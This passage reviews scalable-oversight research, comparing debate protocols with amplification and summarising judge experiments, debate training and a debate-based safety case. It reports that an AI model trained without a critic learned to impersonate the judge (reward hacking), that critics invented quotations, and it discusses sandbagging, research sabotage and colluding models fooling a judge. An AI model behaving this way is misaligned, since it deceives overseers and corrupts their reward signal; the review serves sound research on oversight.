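In amplification, an obfuscated argument corresponds to splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. For example, H might receive 100 plausible subanswers, one of them wrong, and correctly combine them into a wrong answer. The discussion below Barnes and Christiano's post makes the same comparison and adds that telling such a tree from a good one may require unpacking the whole tree. Training the Questioner as an adversary doesn't help, because it can't deliberately ask about a flaw it can't find.

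Irving made the point more generally in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. A model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding the counterevidence that should settle the matter. Irving said that any scalable oversight method, including amplification, could have this problem once it goes beyond what people can reliably supervise.

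### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make Alice write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a debate with three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Bob can now find the flaw in a 100-step argument by checking every step, because he can predict what a person would say about each. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T log T steps of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however large T is.

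People don't always give the same answer, so another version treats each human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

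This version needs a limit on how far small errors can add up. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kε, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgements then grows with K², not with the length of the argument. But that number is impractical with the constants in the published protocol, which require millions of judgements for one disputed step even when K = 1.

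The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately and that the full argument is short enough to write out. The second assumption removes much of the advantage of following a single path. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, discusses models that have learned shortcuts people can't check directly. If a model takes 1,000 steps to answer a question, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can check, the full argument has a million checkable steps. A recursive debate would write out only the first 1,000 steps and then the 1,000 that expand the disputed one. But Bob may not know which step to dispute, so the obfuscation problem returns.

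The post suggests letting Bob give Alice related problems in which he has secretly planted solutions, so that she has to show she can solve problems of that kind. This works in some cases but not in others.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

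1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob forecasts which combinations of subclaims are true, which also gives a probability for each one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this on that subclaim until human judgement can settle it.

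At each level, Alice gains points if she correctly called the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she didn't, and the number of points depends on the size of the error. At every level except the last, the rules measure the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with his forecast for its subclaims. At the last level, they use human judgement instead.

Now suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob forecasts that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he can reject the conclusion while giving every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If human judgement settles the subclaims directly and Alice says Bob has rated one too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so a flaw that Bob can't locate doesn't help her if she can't locate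 it either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, for any Alice, there is a Bob who uses not much more computation than she does and keeps her average payoff roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. Second, if Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims, and makes a stable argument, she earns at least a fixed positive amount on average, whatever Bob does.

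An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that a drug works because two-thirds of studies found that it does. Overturning that majority would mean reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1-in-10 chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails.

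If Alice's only arguments are unstable, she may lose even when she is right, because the rules provide no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d levels, a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates under the new rules. Ordinary recursive debate with q subclaims per level would need about qᵈ debates to catch a hidden flaw by chance, so the new rules reduce the number of debates most when ρ is much smaller than q.

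The theory is still far from a training method. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2 raised to three times the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each split must have only a few parts. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three additional authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

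*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores using a single prover with no opposing debater. Irving, who co-wrote both replies that keep an opposing debater, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." Irving added that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work on a model with superhuman heuristics.

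## Experiments with judges, and why debate drew more of the research

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether judges can tell which debater is right. Most experiments since have compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer before the judge without an opponent. In the usual version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

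### Judges who had not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people, mostly from New York University's debate team, argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but there was no difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a benefit with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help, while model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge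 for the answer directly.

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information, which is different from lacking skill. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and a model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations, so some of the benefit of debate probably came from finding the right passage. A person overseeing a more capable system may have all the relevant material and still be unable to follow it.

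The early work did produce one encouraging trend. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that the comparison had a weakness because the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore used a better calibrated judge and trained the debaters by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points with debate training but did not rise with consultancy training.

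### Judges who were less capable

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. In their debates, two models argued for assigned sides over three rounds and another model judged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with greater general ability were better judges, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge.

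From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success when trusted models supervise stronger ones across a gap of 400 points, in stages if that helps. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, including one about spotting a backdoor in code. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get from a single coin flip, while random players almost never win the other games. It is also extrapolated from fitted lines, on the assumption that ability in the game never levels off.

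Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked the more practical question of when a critic helps a weaker judge who can see the whole task. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. The proposer and critic could both win, so the game wasn't zero-sum. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than making a consultant defend an answer it would reject.

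The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Tasks each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%; 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%; 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
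| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%; 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%; 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%; 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. A critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can then work through that input. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from one independent critique.

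Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Their June rewrite, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The original pairings can't distinguish that explanation from one based on the critic's advantage over the judge.

### People and models judging the same debates

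In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues also avoided hidden texts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges answered before and after reading the debate, and Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

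Five experiments with 507 people mainly compared debate with consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The improvement is evidence that debate can correct people, but the debate judges started below chance and finished less than eight points above it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

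Model judges gave mixed results in more than 40 further experiments. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not a statistically significant drop), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues planted true or false beliefs through the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. Debate did correct some models, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

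These results conflict less with those of Elasky and colleagues than the titles suggest. Gemini 3 Flash judged in both studies. It gained 14 points on logic puzzles, of which it could solve only 12.5% alone, but only three points on the science claims, where it was already right 92.9% of the time and had little room to improve. The tasks also differed in what critics could give the judge to check. A judge can test a program on a particular input, but has no similar way to check a claim about the history of supersonic flight. Finally, Carro and colleagues always made one debater defend a falsehood, whereas the critic in the other study could agree with a correct answer.

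Both studies found no benefit for a judge with about four billion parameters, and Engels and colleagues found that better models make better judges. It is therefore reasonable to think a judge needs some minimum skill before debate helps. The studies changed the task, the baseline and the debaters' roles all at once, so they can't show how much each mattered.

### Training by debate

The 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, but most of these experiments only prompted existing models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate training at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses a model's verdict as the reward.

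The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured her, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The comparison condition omitted Bob.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her answers. With Bob, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak, which was 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. Staying near the peak matters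 more than the two extra points, because on tasks without an answer key nobody could see when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

This success depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge preferred longer text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. Even with the limit, Bob used bold text and capital letters, and he invented quotations when the judge was weakened. They also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

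Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob's lies may be tolerable because the finished system uses only Alice's first answer. That is true as long as false objections don't drown out true ones. Another test suggests that this could be a problem, because a debater can classify solutions correctly and still struggle to convince the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he learned only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

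A rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the standard judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. So a rebuttal may be worth adding only when the judge can do little on its own.

All these model debates were short, and the theory needs long ones, such as the 64 halvings in the larger prime count. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. The experiments so far mostly test whether one or two criticisms help a judge, so they provide little evidence about whether debaters can narrow a huge argument down to one checkable step.

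### Where the research on debate went

After the 2018 paper, Irving hired Barnes to run the human debates at OpenAI that uncovered obfuscated arguments. Researchers at New York University began testing debates about hidden texts. Their first attempts, with only one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. By 2023, Bowman, who worked at both the university and Anthropic, described debate as "Our Primary Scalable-Oversight Agenda" in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Bowman also reported that judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% in Anthropic's early training runs with Claude 2.

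A progress update from Anthropic (2023) described a simpler game than the one in the 2018 paper. The judge reads one continuous conversation and evaluates the whole argument. There is no explicit tree, and the debate doesn't have to be decided on a single point. Anthropic expected this game to be less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take a huge amount of work to settle and that others might be impossible. Google DeepMind followed with the 2024 tests of weak judges and the 2026 training experiment.

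Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. There, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

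1. Training has come close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward, and nobody yet knows how to get this evidence. The second claim requires a form of debate that obfuscated arguments can't win, and human judges who are reliable enough on the questions that reach them. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, so it also depends on that method's assumption that arguments are stable.

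To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in an offline data centre that they reset regularly, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Even with these restrictions, the argument covers only settings where a few errors do little damage, so it would not cover a single disastrous action. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety this way.

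Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on aligning superintelligence. Scalable oversight is one of its six areas, alongside learning theory, complexity theory, model personas, agent foundations and philosophy.

### What became of amplification

Amplification has a shorter history. Ought, a research non-profit, tested amplification's central assumption that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces for others who never see the whole. Ought called this factored cognition. It later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

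OpenAI came closest to using the idea on a large real task in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary remained. People could give feedback on each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of books. Because a book already comes in sections, the experiment avoided the harder problem of deciding how to split a question. Christiano left OpenAI the same year and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to get a model to report what it knows.

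A direct successor to iterated amplification from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. The closest work is the staged supervision that Engels and colleagues analysed, in which each newly trusted model helps to oversee a stronger one. It keeps amplification's repeated rounds but does not split questions into parts. That splitting now appears mainly in debate research, where prover-estimator debate divides each claim into subclaims. Debate became the more active line of research, but it also absorbed this part of amplification.

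### Why debate attracted more work

Irving preferred debate because having humans decompose tasks is inefficient and because machine learning had succeeded at zero-sum games. OpenAI compared the proposed training to AlphaGo Zero and to its own system for the video game Dota 2. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues add that debate may keep working as models improve, because the model being trained also provides the criticism, so the judge gets better help as the answers improve.

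Debate probably also drew more research because it was easier to test, though this is an inference from the kind of experiments people ran. A researcher can test a short debate by prompting two existing models with questions whose answers are known and counting the judge's correct verdicts. Testing amplification first requires a good way to split questions, and its main expected benefit appears only after repeated rounds of training. Debate also had a committed advocate in Irving, who took it to several institutions, while Christiano moved on to other problems.

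None of this shows that debate is better than amplification, because none of the experiments described here compares the two on the same task. They compare debate with consultancy, direct answers or a lone model. The versions of debate that are easiest to test are also the furthest from the original theory. A finding that one critique helps a judge could also support amplification, since a person splitting up a question can ask an assistant to look for mistakes.

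Although debate is popular among researchers, no leading lab is publicly known to train its released models by full debate. Irving believes, without claiming inside knowledge, that labs have for some time trained reasoning models against a model's critique of their work. This training is closer to the DeepMind experiment's comparison condition, which had a judge but no opponent, than to debate.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect the current generation of models to judge the training of the next, because people can't quickly judge attempts that may run to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). People would instead design the rules of the debate and audit the results. This changes the 2018 plan considerably, since human verdicts would no longer directly determine the reward. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying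 to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

Christiano, Irving and Amodei, who wrote the 2018 paper, have since taken different directions. Christiano doubts that any single current approach will be enough. Irving recalls that Amodei, now head of Anthropic, argued around 2018 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving was less confident of this than Amodei, and still is. Resolution is spreading its effort over several approaches because Irving thinks neither it nor the labs know which will work.
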